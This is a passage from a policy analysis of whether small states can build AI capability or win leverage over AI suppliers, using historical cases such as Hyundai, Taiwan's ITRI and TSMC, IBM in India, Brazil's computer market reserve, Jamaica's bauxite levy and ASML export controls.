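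Most countries did not catch up. Wade cites a World Bank count in which only 13 of the 101 countries that were middle-income in 1960 had reached high income by 2008. Between 1970 and 2010, average income rose from about 20% to 80% of the American level in Taiwan and from 10% to 70% in South Korea, but only from 15% to 30% in Brazil. Most of the non-Western countries that succeeded had small populations compared with Brazil or India, but South Korea already had more than 30 million people in 1970.

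### Apprenticeship in South Korea

In *Asia's Next Giant*, Amsden (1989) thought Gerschenkron paid too little attention to how a latecomer learns to compete. A firm gains no advantage from having the same machines as its competitors. Korean firms had to survive on low wages, subsidies and many small improvements on the factory floor until their productivity caught up. Amsden distinguished imitation, in which a firm copies foreign products and teaches itself, from apprenticeship, in which it pays foreign companies for licenses and instruction.

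Korean shipbuilding shows the difference foreign help could make. The Korea Shipbuilding and Engineering Corporation had worked for some thirty years with almost none. When Hyundai entered the industry in the early 1970s, its first tanker was fourteen times the size of the older firm's largest ship. Hyundai bought its dockyard design from one Scottish firm and its ship design from another, and sent more than seventy engineers to Scotland. It also hired experienced European shipbuilders for two or three years, and Kawasaki of Japan trained 200 Hyundai staff.

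Hyundai's first customer required an exact copy of a ship that the Scottish yard had built. That yard had room for only half a ship at a time, so Hyundai also built in halves, and its halves did not fit together. Hyundai set up a design office of 300 people to correct the mistakes. Customers refused five ships, most for late delivery, and a new Hyundai shipping company took them over. The government helped by requiring Korean-owned ships to carry the country's crude oil. By 1983 Hyundai had 900 designers and bought outside designs only for special-purpose ships. In 1986 it still cost Hyundai more to make a basic design ($300,000) than to buy one ($200,000), but the company expected its own designers to be cheaper in the long run.

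South Korea's state steel company, POSCO, trained 597 people in Japan and Austria before its first mill opened in 1973. Foreign engineers worked about 119,000 hours on the mill's first phase and only 491 on the third, which added almost three times as much capacity. POSCO left computerized process controls out of the first two phases because it believed they would interfere with learning, so its staff collected and analyzed the data by hand. By the time POSCO built its second mill, Japanese steelmakers had become reluctant to teach a competitor, and most of the technology came from Europe.

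South Korea's government paid for much of this learning. It owned the banks, and according to Amsden's essay *East Asia's Challenge* (The American Prospect, 1990), the most favored firms could borrow abroad at interest rates below inflation, while borrowers on the informal market paid 15 to 20% above it. In return, firms in nearly every industry had to meet export targets. Exports were a useful test because foreign customers had no reason to buy bad products to please the government. The state also let some protected firms fail. Shinjin sold more cars than Hyundai in the 1960s, but when it went bankrupt the government gave its factories to Daewoo. Amsden thought subsidies had proved disastrous in countries that did not discipline firms this way, but she acknowledged that corruption was pervasive in South Korea and that the government repressed labor.

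World Trade Organization rules have since banned most export subsidies, with exceptions for the poorest countries. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, argued that less industrialized countries still had plenty of ways to promote industry under these rules and should tie all support to measurable results.

A country of three million could send seventy engineers to Scotland, as Korea did, but it would have more trouble copying the rest of the Korean method. Few of its companies could absorb five unsold tankers, and its government could not easily replace a failed national champion. Amsden left Singapore and Hong Kong out of her theory because neither had started with an economy based on agriculture or raw materials.

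### Taiwan from the RCA license to TSMC

Taiwan had about 16 million people in the mid-1970s, and its electronics industry mostly assembled products for Western companies. In 1973 the economics ministry merged three laboratories into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). It had 400 employees, ten with doctorates, according to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance*. A year later the minister, Sun Yun-suan, approved a four-year, $10 million project to develop integrated circuits, according to the IT History Society's *Chintay Shih*. Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese-American engineer at the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), drew up the plan.

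Taiwan's government asked 14 American companies for proposals. RCA offered the best terms, for a fee of $3.5 million, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication. ITRI signed the license on March 5, 1976, and sent 19 engineers to RCA the next month, according to Taiwan Today. Other accounts give 30 to 40 trainees, perhaps because they include later groups. The engineers learned chip design in New Jersey, manufacturing in Ohio, testing in California or equipment management in Florida.

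RCA's process made chips with features 7.5 microns wide, when the American frontier was 3 microns, according to Business Next, a Taiwanese business magazine. But it was reliable and good enough for electronic watches. ITRI built a demonstration factory over the objections of some officials and overseas engineers, who argued that the state should create good conditions for innovation and leave manufacturing and sales to others, according to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan during the 1970s* (2024). Robert Tsao, a member of the project who later ran a chip company, explains in the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2012) that the factory had to mass-produce chips and sell them before ITRI could hand the technology to private industry. The factory opened in 1977, and within six months 70% of its chips worked, compared with 50% in RCA's own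 factories.

In 1980 ITRI turned the project into a company, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), and gave it the factory, the instructions and key engineers. The technology was still years behind. ITRI's president, Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, doubted that Taiwan could compete in developing advanced chips, but he thought it could manufacture chips that other companies had designed. TSMC was founded on this plan in 1987, with capital and a more advanced process from the Dutch company Philips, and staff and training from ITRI. Eleven years after the RCA license, Taiwan was still importing its technology, but it now had engineers who could improve it.

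Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) spread its knowledge through planned staff turnover. It aimed for 15% of its employees to leave each year, and about 85% of those who left joined Taiwanese firms. Engineers of Chinese descent at American companies advised Taiwan's government, mostly as volunteers, and some moved to Taiwan. The National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute* describes ITRI as a "technology intermediary" that found foreign technology, adapted it and passed it on.

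The same methods did not always work. Taiwan made biotechnology a priority in 1982, and the National Academies found only modest results thirty years later. Taiwan also failed to follow Japan and South Korea into assembling and exporting cars, according to the *Roundtable on Rick Doner, Gregory Noble and John Ravenhill*. Chips suited Taiwan better because hundreds of thousands of people there already worked in electronics. France, a much richer country, spent heavily on Plan Calcul in the same period to build a rival to IBM, but never reached competitive scale. According to Asterisk, the plan failed because France tried to start at the frontier without an industry that could absorb the technology.

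A country of three million could afford the RCA project and staff a team of its size, but it could not reproduce the conditions that supported the project in Taiwan. ITRI recruited about 400 top graduates a year, who could work there for four years instead of doing ordinary military service, and a large assembly industry was ready to use what ITRI learned.

### Singapore and the multinationals

Singapore had fewer than two million people at independence in 1965, so it is the closest of the three to today's small states. It relied on state-owned enterprises and on foreign companies, which mostly owned their local operations outright. The government distrusted local capitalists and, unlike South Korea's, avoided building them up. Average income rose from about 15% of the American level in 1965 to nearly 70% by the mid-1990s, according to Wade.

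Singapore relied on foreign owners and foreign technology throughout, which looks like the dependence that Cardoso and Faletto described. But the state owned the land, ran a competent and largely honest civil service, controlled much of the country's savings, and could decide which industries to court. In the 1970s it opened training centers jointly with foreign manufacturers, including the Indian firm Tata, the German camera maker Rollei and Philips. Rollei collapsed in 1981, but the workers it had trained stayed and could move to other employers.

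Singapore learned to run factories well and then to attract more demanding ones. Unlike South Korea, it did not produce many local firms that could compete with the foreign companies they had learned from. Singapore's approach may be more realistic for a state that will never develop a complete technology itself, but it leaves the state dependent on the factories' owners, who can move away.

### How much was due to policy

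Economists disagree about what the subsidies achieved. Rodrik (1995) summarizes an orthodox account in which South Korea and Taiwan grew because they opened up to trade and specialized in what they did best. In 1993 the World Bank concluded that efforts to promote particular industries in East Asia had generally not worked. Wade argued in *Governing the Market* (1990) that the state, alongside market forces, played a leading role in Taiwan's development. In a later paper he still defends that view but concedes that there is no decisive evidence on the effects of these interventions. The engineering histories are easier to trust, and they show that Hyundai learned to design ships, whatever the subsidies did for national growth.

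Taiwan and South Korea also had help that their own policies could not have secured. The United States wanted strong allies next to China and North Korea. From 1951 to 1965 it gave Taiwan about $600 million a year in aid (in 2016 dollars), more per person than any other country received. South Korea sent 320,000 troops to Vietnam and received tens of billions of dollars in grants, loans, technology and preferential access to markets. The United States also opened its market to both countries' exports and let them protect their own markets. It did not push for industrialization in the Philippines, where it saw no comparable threat.

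Few small states can expect this today. The June 2026 cutoff applied even to allies. A state in a strategic location might still get favorable treatment, but Washington would need a reason to want it to be able to build AI, not just buy it.

### What carries over to AI

People who ran a licensed factory learned how to make its product, but people who use an AI service learn only how to use it. When a tax office uses a frontier model to summarize documents, its staff learn useful skills, such as writing instructions, checking the answers and reorganizing their work. They learn nothing about how the developer chose the training data or what it did when a training run failed. They also cannot take the model apart to copy it, because it stays on the developer's servers. By contrast, a Taiwanese firm launched a copy of IBM's PS/2 computer in 1988, a year after the original.

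The nearest equivalent to reverse engineering is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. The leading American developers forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models. The Japanese firms that taught POSCO became cautious only after it had learned to compete with them, whereas AI developers already treat their customers as possible rivals.

Having several suppliers helps small states less with frontier AI than it helped Taiwan with earlier technology. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the use of frontier models is spread across about a dozen providers, so a small state can shop around for access. But Taiwan wanted instruction, which the developers of the best models do not sell.

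AI services might slow learning. POSCO held off using its computers for a time so that engineers would understand the process, and a ministry that hands its programming to AI agents gives its own staff less practice. But a frontier model can also help engineers learn by explaining published methods, writing training code and finding errors in it. An engineer in Uruguay can get help at home that RCA's trainees had to go overseas for. The model cannot supply the chips for large experiments or the methods its developer has kept secret.

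Much of the knowledge needed to build language models is public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its reasoning model R1 and released the weights. The leading American companies disclose much less about their best systems, so a small state can learn a lot from published research about building earlier models but less about building the current best ones.

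Engineers can learn more from open weights than from a service, because they can run the model, examine it and retrain it on their own data. But open weights usually come without the training data, so engineers learn less about how the model was made. A national program in Singapore trained its first SEA-LION language models from scratch in 2023, then built later versions on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. This gave it better models for less money, but less practice in training from scratch. Switzerland went further in 2025 with Apertus, whose developers published the data and the training code along with the weights. Switzerland could draw on two leading technical universities and a national supercomputer, which few countries of its size have.

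Reproducing older AI models also gets cheaper quickly. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, reproduced GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in a day on eight rented chips for $672. A university in a small country can afford many such projects. Taiwan's chip industry started in roughly this way, with a manufacturing process behind the frontier. It could sell the resulting chips because watches did not require more advanced ones and Taiwanese wages were low. A small state has no such advantage in AI, because computing chips cost about as much there as anywhere else and customers can switch to a better model in an afternoon.

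An older or smaller model could still find users where foreign suppliers have little interest, such as in a language with few speakers or in processing confidential records within the country. The government would probably be the main customer, so developers would not face the test that exporting gave South Korean firms. The government could test them another way, for example by paying them only if officials prefer their system to a foreign one in blind comparisons.

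Small states may learn best through people who have worked at leading AI companies. The three founders of Mistral, the French AI company, had been researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta, two of them in Meta's Paris laboratory. They learned from foreign employers, much as workers in Singapore learned from multinationals. They would have learned far less in a sales office or a data center. A small state has fewer such people abroad, and its universities cannot match the salaries that the leading companies pay. Still, Taiwan began with 19 trainees. If 19 researchers returned to a country of three million, their first problem would be finding enough compute to work with.

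## What happened when poorer countries set terms for foreign technology firms?

South Korea and Taiwan paid foreign companies to teach them. Around the same time, other poor countries tried to change the terms on which foreign companies could do business with them. They demanded shares in local subsidiaries, cheaper licenses and higher taxes, and sometimes got them. The usual explanation for their successes comes from mining, where a company that leaves has to abandon what it has built.

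### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a foreign company invests, it can choose among several countries, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has dug a mine, it cannot move the mine, so the host can ask for more. Vernon later summed up the host governments' attitude as "What have you done for me lately?" (Eden 2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*).

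Suppose a mine costs $100 million to open and then earns $30 million a year above its running costs. A company that could earn 15% elsewhere will open the mine only if it keeps at least $15 million a year, so the host country can take at most the other $15 million. Once the mine is open, the company can't get its $100 million back to invest elsewhere. It does better to run the mine than to abandon it as long as it keeps anything at all, so the host can ask for almost the whole $30 million.

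A careful company can prepare for the risk of seizure. Theodore Moran's study of Chilean copper, *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (1975), compares two American firms. Kennecott tied its mine to customers and lenders in several countries, so that a seizure would hurt them too. Anaconda did not. When Chile nationalized the mines in 1971, Kennecott recovered nearly the full value of its investment and Anaconda got no compensation, according to Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*.

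The same paper reviews tests of Vernon's idea outside mining, where it does much worse. Factories cost less than mines and companies can move them more easily. A technology company can also keep introducing new products, so the host always has something to lose by driving it away. In Mexico's car industry, the government had the most bargaining power before foreign manufacturers entered, because they wanted access to its market. Even fixed assets did not protect Canada, a middle power, from retaliation when it tried to take more control of its oil industry in the 1980s. The oil companies moved their rigs out of the country, canceled new investments and enlisted the American government.

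A company that sells AI over the internet has even less at stake in the country than a car maker. Leaving data centers aside, it may own nothing there except a sales office. The customer is more likely than the supplier to sink money into the relationship, by retraining staff and rebuilding procedures around one supplier's product, so the bargain can shift in the supplier's favor over time.

### India and IBM

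IBM had run a wholly owned subsidiary in India since 1952. *Quest for Self-Sufficiency in Technological Development* (Negandhi and Palia, 1987) reports that IBM supplied almost three-quarters of the computers installed there between 1967 and 1972. Many were IBM 1401s, a model from around 1960, which the company imported second-hand, reconditioned in Bombay and leased at its standard worldwide rates. Computer models that reached India in those years had been on the American market for 8.3 years on average, up from 4.4 years in the early 1960s. The government asked IBM in 1966 and again in 1968 to sell part of the subsidiary to Indians. IBM said it would rather leave, and the government dropped the request.

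India's Foreign Exchange Regulation Act of 1973 gave the government stronger powers by requiring most foreign firms to cut their ownership to 40%. Firms with sophisticated technology could keep 74%, and firms that only exported could keep full ownership. The central bank put IBM in the 40% group, on the grounds that it mainly leased old machines. In 1976 IBM offered to accept 40% of a company running its four data centers if it could keep full ownership of the rest of its Indian business, and to export everything its Indian factory made. The government refused in November 1977, and IBM closed its Indian business in May 1978. The Wire notes that many Indians credit or blame George Fernandes, then industry minister, for IBM's exit, though the ownership dispute was well advanced before he took office.

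India's main advantage was that it now had other suppliers. European and Japanese firms had entered the business, and engineers could build small computers from components that several companies sold. IBM lost little by leaving, since the subsidiary earned 0.07% of its worldwide net income. Giving in would have hurt it much more, because IBM operated in some 125 countries and a concession to India would have encouraged others to ask for the same. Nigeria and Indonesia were making similar demands that year. Smaller competitors had less to protect. The British firm ICL cut its share to 40%, and the American firm Burroughs formed a joint venture with the Indian company Tata.

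Indian firms then took most of the market. Four private companies entered, one of them founded by 200 former IBM employees, and a state company took over maintaining IBM's machines. From 1978 to 1980, Hindustan Computers and DCM supplied about two-thirds of the roughly 960 systems installed. Joseph Grieco argued in *Between dependency and autonomy* that the case showed a developing country could improve its position against a multinational over time, contrary to Marxist theories of dependency. Evans had argued in *Dependent Development* that multinationals would dominate any industry built on proprietary technology, but he accepted that the Indian computer industry seemed to contradict this.

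Some of the evidence for India's technical progress is weaker than it looks. The average lag behind the American market fell to 2.6 years by 1978–80, but this figure covers foreign models, so it mostly reflects Indian buyers' ability to import newer machines. The lag had already fallen to 3.7 years while IBM was still in India. Negandhi and Palia also compare the memory in a 1978 DCM computer, at 6 cents a bit, with the 21 cents a bit of a machine IBM had hoped to sell in India, but the IBM machine dated from 1965, and memory had become much cheaper everywhere by then.

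The arrangement lasted about six years. In November 1984 the government relaxed its import rules, and IBM soon won contracts with the railways and the oil industry. In 1980 IBM had started looking for a way to return, and its first customer was the state company that had been maintaining its old machines, according to Business Today. The Indian manufacturers did not become world competitors. The country's later success came in software and services, according to MIT's *The tech revolution that wasn’t*.

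IBM left India, a country of more than 600 million people, to protect the company's ownership rule, so a country of three million should not expect to change a global policy by threatening to shut a supplier out. Nor could it easily support four new manufacturers. It could copy India's maintenance arrangement, since a few hundred trained people were enough to keep the installed computers running after IBM left. That works for equipment a country already has, but not for a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the country would have nothing to maintain after the developer left.

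### Brazil's reserved market

Brazil instead excluded foreign firms from part of its computer market. From 1977 only Brazilian companies could make small computers, while IBM and Burroughs kept the market for mainframes, the largest machines. A 1984 law extended this "market reserve" to October 1992 and defined a Brazilian company as one in which Brazilian residents held all the voting shares and at least 70% of total shares. A company could license foreign technology for a product once, and then had to develop the next version itself. The political scientist Emanuel Adler, in *The Power of Ideology* (1987), credits the policy to a small group of engineers and officials who believed that Brazil could develop its own technology and gradually won over the rest of the government.

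Brazil had the world's eighth-largest computer market, worth about $4 billion in 1986. Beck (2012), in *Computer Bargaining in México and Brazil 1970-1990*, argues that the market's potential size kept foreign companies interested despite the restrictions. The foreign companies' share of equipment sales fell from 77% in 1979 to 45% in 1986. The number of Brazilian firms rose from 4 in 1977 to 310 in 1986, and their workforce quadrupled in five years to about 34,600. Brazilian firms employed 189 graduates in product development for every $100 million of sales, compared with 19 at foreign firms.

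These engineers could do serious work. Fifty of them at Cobra, the state computer company, spent six years and $20 million writing a legal equivalent of the Unix operating system, which won international certification in 1989. Cobra soon abandoned the system because it did not sell. Itautec, which belonged to a bank, did better with machines for automating bank branches. But all the Brazilian firms together spent $154 million on research and development in 1986, less than a thirtieth of what IBM spent, and they still relied on foreign chips.

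Under these rules, Brazilian buyers paid more for computers. In 1987 a standard personal computer with a printer cost $5,850 in Brazil and $1,850 in the United States, and smugglers sold it for $2,460. By Beck's account, smuggled machines made up about a quarter of all microcomputers in Brazil. Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, made a more careful comparison, using the newspaper prices of 513 models to estimate what buyers paid for each feature, such as memory or disk space, and then pricing the same machine in both countries. They estimate that Brazilian computers generally cost 70–100% more and were three to five years behind. Their year-by-year estimates of the price gap are lower, at 87% in 1984 and 27% in 1988, though official exchange rates distort some of them.

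Manufacturers in Brazil opposed the policy, and so did the United States. Car makers, whose exports depended on electronics, refused to rely on local suppliers, and the federation of São Paulo industries pressed the government to let firms buy foreign technology more freely. The United States opened a trade case in 1985. In November 1987 President Reagan announced 100% tariffs on a list of Brazilian goods, to make up for an estimated $105 million in lost American sales. Brazil threatened to stop buying the same value of American wheat, fertilizer and sulfur. It also passed a software copyright law, allowed Microsoft to license its latest operating system and held back approval of a local copy of Apple's Macintosh. Washington suspended the tariffs in February 1988, and Brazil kept the reserve.

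Brazil's computer policy ended after voters elected Fernando Collor, who had promised to dismantle it and took office in 1990. Quality-adjusted prices had been falling by about 4.6% a quarter and began falling by about 15%. Several manufacturers collapsed. Many engineers lost their jobs, and others ended up selling computers for joint ventures with foreign firms. Peter Evans, in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), is less gloomy about the result, because Brazil had acquired companies and skilled people that foreign firms wanted as partners.

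A small state cannot copy the market reserve, because its market is too small for foreign firms to accept restrictions or for local firms to survive their early years. Even Brazil's market was too small to pay for research on the scale the industry needed. A small state would also fare worse in a trade dispute, since few large countries would be hurt much if it stopped buying their wheat. Brazil's bank machines are a more useful example. Itautec had its parent company as a customer and a product that foreign suppliers had not designed for Brazilian banks. A small country can offer a local firm both advantages.

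### Decision 24 and the price of technology

Chile, Colombia, Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador formed the Andean Pact in 1969 to remove tariffs among themselves. Chile, Bolivia and Ecuador each had fewer than ten million people. A foreign company could have picked whichever member offered the best terms and sold into all five, so in December 1970 the members adopted a common code, Decision 24. A foreign firm that wanted tariff-free access to the whole market had to sell a majority of its shares to local investors within 15 years, or 20 in Bolivia and Ecuador. Each year it could send home profits of no more than 14% of its investment. Governments had to screen technology licenses and reject clauses that barred exports or forced the buyer to purchase parts from the licensor.

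The economist Constantine Vaitsos, who worked for the Pact's secretariat, supplied much of the evidence for screening. In *Intercountry Income Distribution and Transnational Enterprises* (1974), he compared what foreign-owned drug companies in Colombia paid their parent companies for ingredients with world market prices. On average they paid 155% more. If an ingredient costs $100 elsewhere and the parent charges $255, then $155 of profit leaves Colombia recorded as a cost, and the subsidiary pays no Colombian tax on it. The companies had declared an average profit rate of 6.1%. After Vaitsos corrected the prices and added royalties and consultancy fees, the average was 79.1%.

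Colombia had already been screening licenses for several years. By Vaitsos's count, its royalties committee reviewed 395 contracts between 1967 and 1971 and rejected 61. It approved the others after negotiating changes, which cut royalty payments by about 40%, or some $8 million a year. The licensors had already developed the technology, so selling it in Colombia cost them very little, and a lower royalty was better than none. Many had also asked for far more than they would accept, because nobody had checked before.

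Colombia won these savings through its own committee, which had started work more than three years before the Pact adopted Decision 24, so they are evidence for screening rather than for joint action. The joint rules on ownership and profits proved harder to keep. Chile's military government, which took power in 1973, wanted foreign investment and passed its own law offering investors better terms. The other members raised the profit limit to 20% in 1976, but Chile left the Pact that October. The remaining governments applied the code unevenly, and after the debt crisis of 1982 they all needed foreign capital. In 1987 they replaced Decision 24 with a code that left most choices to each country, and in 1991 they agreed to treat foreign investors like local ones.

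Members gained by offering foreign investors looser terms than the others did, so the common code lasted only as long as every government valued the common market more than its next foreign investor. Membership did give Bolivia and Ecuador a common code with easier deadlines for them, which they could not have won alone.

A ministry in a country of three million could do what Colombia's committee did, because checking contracts takes a few skilled officials and no market power. The saving depends on how much the supplier is overcharging. Cloud and AI companies publish list prices but negotiate discounts in private, so a small government often cannot tell whether it is paying more than a similar customer elsewhere unless it investigates, as Colombia did. But an AI supplier that is short of chips can sell the same capacity to someone else, whereas nothing prevented a drug company from licensing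 one more country.

### Jamaica's bauxite levy

Jamaica, which had about two million people in 1974, is the only small state among the four cases that acted alone. It was a leading producer of bauxite, the ore of aluminum, in an industry controlled by four large North American companies, Alcoa, Alcan, Kaiser and Reynolds. The price of oil had risen from $3 to nearly $12 a barrel, and Prime Minister Michael Manley needed foreign exchange. An all-Jamaican team negotiated with the companies but could not agree on taxation, according to the Jamaica Observer's *The contentious bauxite levy 40 years after* (2014). In May 1974 Manley announced that Jamaica would cancel the old agreements and impose a levy, which parliament backdated to January.

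The levy solved the problem that Vaitsos had found in Colombia. The companies mostly sold Jamaican bauxite to their own refineries, so they could set its price, and therefore their taxable profit, almost as they liked. Jamaica instead charged 7.5% of the publicly listed price of the aluminum ingot that each ton of ore would yield. Mayer Matalon, one of the scheme's designers, argued against any deal in which companies paid only if they made a profit, Go-Jamaica reports. At an ingot price of 30 cents a pound, the levy came to $11.72 a ton. On the 15 million tons that Jamaica mined at its peak, that is about $176 million a year, compared with the roughly $25 million that the government had earlier collected from the whole industry.

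The aluminum companies had good reason to pay Jamaica's levy in the short run, because they had mines and refineries there and some American refineries could process Jamaican ore better than any other. Several other producing countries followed with levies, and bauxite prices rose sharply, according to a study by UNIDO, the United Nations industrial agency. But Australia, which produced more than a third of the bauxite mined in the ten countries UNIDO studied, did not impose a comparable tax, and the companies made their new investments there and in Guinea and Brazil. Alcoa got 84% of its bauxite from the Caribbean in 1972 and 38% in 1975, according to *Bauxite Dependency*.

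Jamaica mined about 18% of the world's bauxite in the 1970s and about 2% in 2018, according to Jamaica Observer (2022). The US Geological Survey puts its share at 1.4% in 2024. The levy caused only part of this decline. Alcoa's shift had begun before 1974, and Australia and Guinea have very large deposits that companies would have mined anyway. Jamaica's output also fell far less than its share, from 15 million tons to about 10 million in 2018.

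The levy succeeded as a source of revenue for a long time. At $11.72 a ton, even 10 million tons would bring in $117 million, more than four times the earlier revenue, though Jamaica later lowered the rate and inflation reduced what the money could buy. The country lost jobs, as well as refineries that companies built elsewhere. Carlton Davis, an official who helped create the levy, said forty years later that much of the proceeds had been lost (Stabroek News, 2014).

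Jamaica's success depended on supplying a large share of something the companies already needed. Few small states are in that position with AI, and those that are supply materials, equipment or sites rather than buy services. A small state that only buys AI can tax it, but the supplier can add the tax to the price or leave without abandoning a local plant such as a refinery.

### What separated the gains from the losses

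India's market mattered too little to IBM for exclusion to change the company's mind, while licensors in Colombia would have earned nothing by refusing. The outcomes also differed partly because Colombia asked for lower royalties and India imposed an ownership rule. A lower royalty in one private contract costs a company only the money, but an ownership rule can spread to every country where the company operates, so the company will resist it more than the size of that one market would justify. A small state will therefore do better to ask for terms that cost the supplier little and set no precedent, such as a private discount.

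Jamaica earned revenue for years from investments that companies could not move, but companies make their next investment elsewhere. A state gains most soon after it raises its demands, and it needs to turn the money into something lasting before the old assets wear out. It has less time to do this with technology, because a computer is out of date in a few years, while a bauxite mine is useful for decades. The host then needs the supplier's next model.

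India could let IBM leave only because it had engineers who could build small computers and the parts had just become available to buy. In 1968, when computers meant mainframes, India had few alternatives and backed down in its dispute with IBM. In AI, a small state's best chance of a good deal may likewise come when cheap alternatives have just become good enough for most of its offices.

Common terms broke down wherever someone could gain by getting around them. Brazilian buyers turned to smugglers, Chile offered investors better terms, and Australia went on selling untaxed bauxite. India's terms held up better because the government controlled imports of large machines, which were hard to smuggle. A small government can at least bring its own ministries, hospitals and universities under one contract, and it needs agreement from fewer people than India did.

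### Did the terms slow growth?

Critics argue that these policies did more harm than good. *Reassessing FERA*, a study of British firms' responses to the 1973 act, reports that economists have generally taken a negative view of its effects on India. India's software exports took off only after the government changed course in the 1980s, and grew by 33% a year from 1990, according to *Making Electronics in India* (Mistree 2019). In Brazil, Luzio and Greenstein estimated that buyers of legal microcomputers would have gained $716 million from American prices between 1984 and 1988, a third of what they spent, though the published version of the paper (1995) puts the loss at close to 20%. The estimate leaves out the wider harm to firms that cannot get good computers, which also do worse at everything else.

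Defenders reply that open markets had not brought poor countries the best technology either. IBM faced almost no competition in India when it was leasing second-hand machines there from around 1960. Defenders also say that price comparisons leave out what engineers learned. India's programmers were ready when foreign demand for software arrived, and some had trained at firms that grew up after IBM left. But Business Today acknowledges that IBM had trained many others, so the programmers' skills are not clear evidence for either side. National growth rates do not settle the matter, because the debt crisis of the 1980s hit Latin American countries whether their policies were strict or loose.

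The evidence against closed markets is strongest for Brazilian personal computers, and even if protection helped local firms learn, the government may have been able to get the same benefit for less money. In 1986 buyers lost $277 million by Luzio and Greenstein's first estimate, or about $150 million if the lower percentage applies to that year. The whole Brazilian industry spent $154 million on research and development. Even at the lower figure, the amount buyers lost would have covered nearly all of that research, so the government could have funded it directly and let people buy computers at world prices. A small state has even more reason to do so, because every office and school would pay the higher prices while only a few firms learned anything.

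## Does supplying an essential part of the AI supply chain give a small state leverage?

Jamaica could tax the aluminum companies because they needed its ore. Some advisers now urge countries without frontier AI to seek similar leverage by supplying something the leading AI companies can't easily buy elsewhere. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes this specialization as one of four strategies. The paper recommends that a government pick one or two niches where its industry is already strong, invest heavily in them, and give itself the power to block foreign takeovers. The government could then offer AI companies what they need in return for long-term access to models or compute.

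Supplying an essential part of the AI supply chain gives a small state leverage only if several conditions hold at once. Buyers must have few substitutes. The state must have legal control over the supplier, and no stronger state can also have a claim to that control. Stopping supply must harm the state less than giving in would. Buyers must also keep needing the input, even though a threat gives them a reason to look for a replacement.

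Several inputs in the AI supply chain have few substitutes. Akimitsu measures each step of the chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market split equally between two scores 5,000. The use of frontier models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410. The memory chips that sit beside AI processors score 4,174, the advanced packaging that joins the two scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000.

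Many of these inputs make up a tiny part of the final cost. If a metal accounts for 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price makes the chip only 0.1% more expensive, but the chip can't be made without it. A supplier country can therefore raise its price a lot without adding much to buyers' costs. To win something larger, such as guaranteed access to AI, it would have to convince buyers that it might stop selling.

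### ASML and the Dutch export licenses

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. It also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. With 18 million people, the Netherlands is too large to count as a small state by the usual cutoff, but no country of its size has a stronger chokepoint in the AI supply chain.

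In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and American officials looked for a way to stop the sale. They could require an American license only if American parts made up more than 25% of the machine's value. An audit found that the parts did not exceed that threshold, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. So the United States had to persuade the Dutch. American officials held at least four rounds of talks with them, and in July 2019 gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report at the White House. The license had expired unused at the end of June, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

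In June 2023 the Netherlands decided to restrict ASML's best DUV machines too. Washington had brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations, according to *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (van der Lugt, 2024). In October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to two older models by lowering the 25% threshold for American content to zero. The Dutch took back the licensing of those machines in September 2024 by adopting American wording, according to Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024).

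So it was Washington that was using the chokepoint against China. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) attributes this to Dutch dependence on the United States for security and components. For example, ASML's EUV light sources come from a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. China has no comparable dependence that would stop it from withholding its rare earths.

Their position gave the Dutch some influence over American policy. The first American controls of October 2022 left out etching machines, an American specialty, until Dutch companies complained. But Dutch influence mostly consisted of slowing American policy and changing its details. The Dutch government also says it shares the concern about Chinese chipmaking, so it did not act purely under pressure.

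Congress may soon make Dutch consent unnecessary. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give allied supplier countries 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, with one possible 90-day extension. If an ally did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that ally's exports and to the servicing of machines already in certain Chinese factories. If the ally complied but later loosened its rules, the American controls would return within 60 days.

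ASML earned 33% of its revenue in China in 2025 and expected about 20% in 2026, according to a question to the Dutch government in Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma (2026). The proposed MATCH Act could cost it up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China might also retaliate against companies that comply. A Chinese government decree from April 2026 allows countermeasures against foreign laws of this kind, and the government plans to list foreign organizations that help apply such laws.

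The Dutch have protested loudly. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Members of parliament wrote to Congress in early December, while Prime Minister Rob Jetten looked for European support (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). In June, when members of parliament had asked whether European law could protect companies, Sjoerdsma declined to speculate about using any particular instrument (Sjoerdsma, 2026).

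None of these protests included a threat to withhold machines from American chipmakers. Such a threat would be hard to carry out because factories could keep making chips with the machines they already have. A halt to servicing would hurt chipmakers sooner, but the United States could respond by withholding parts, weapons or cloud services.

### Nexperia

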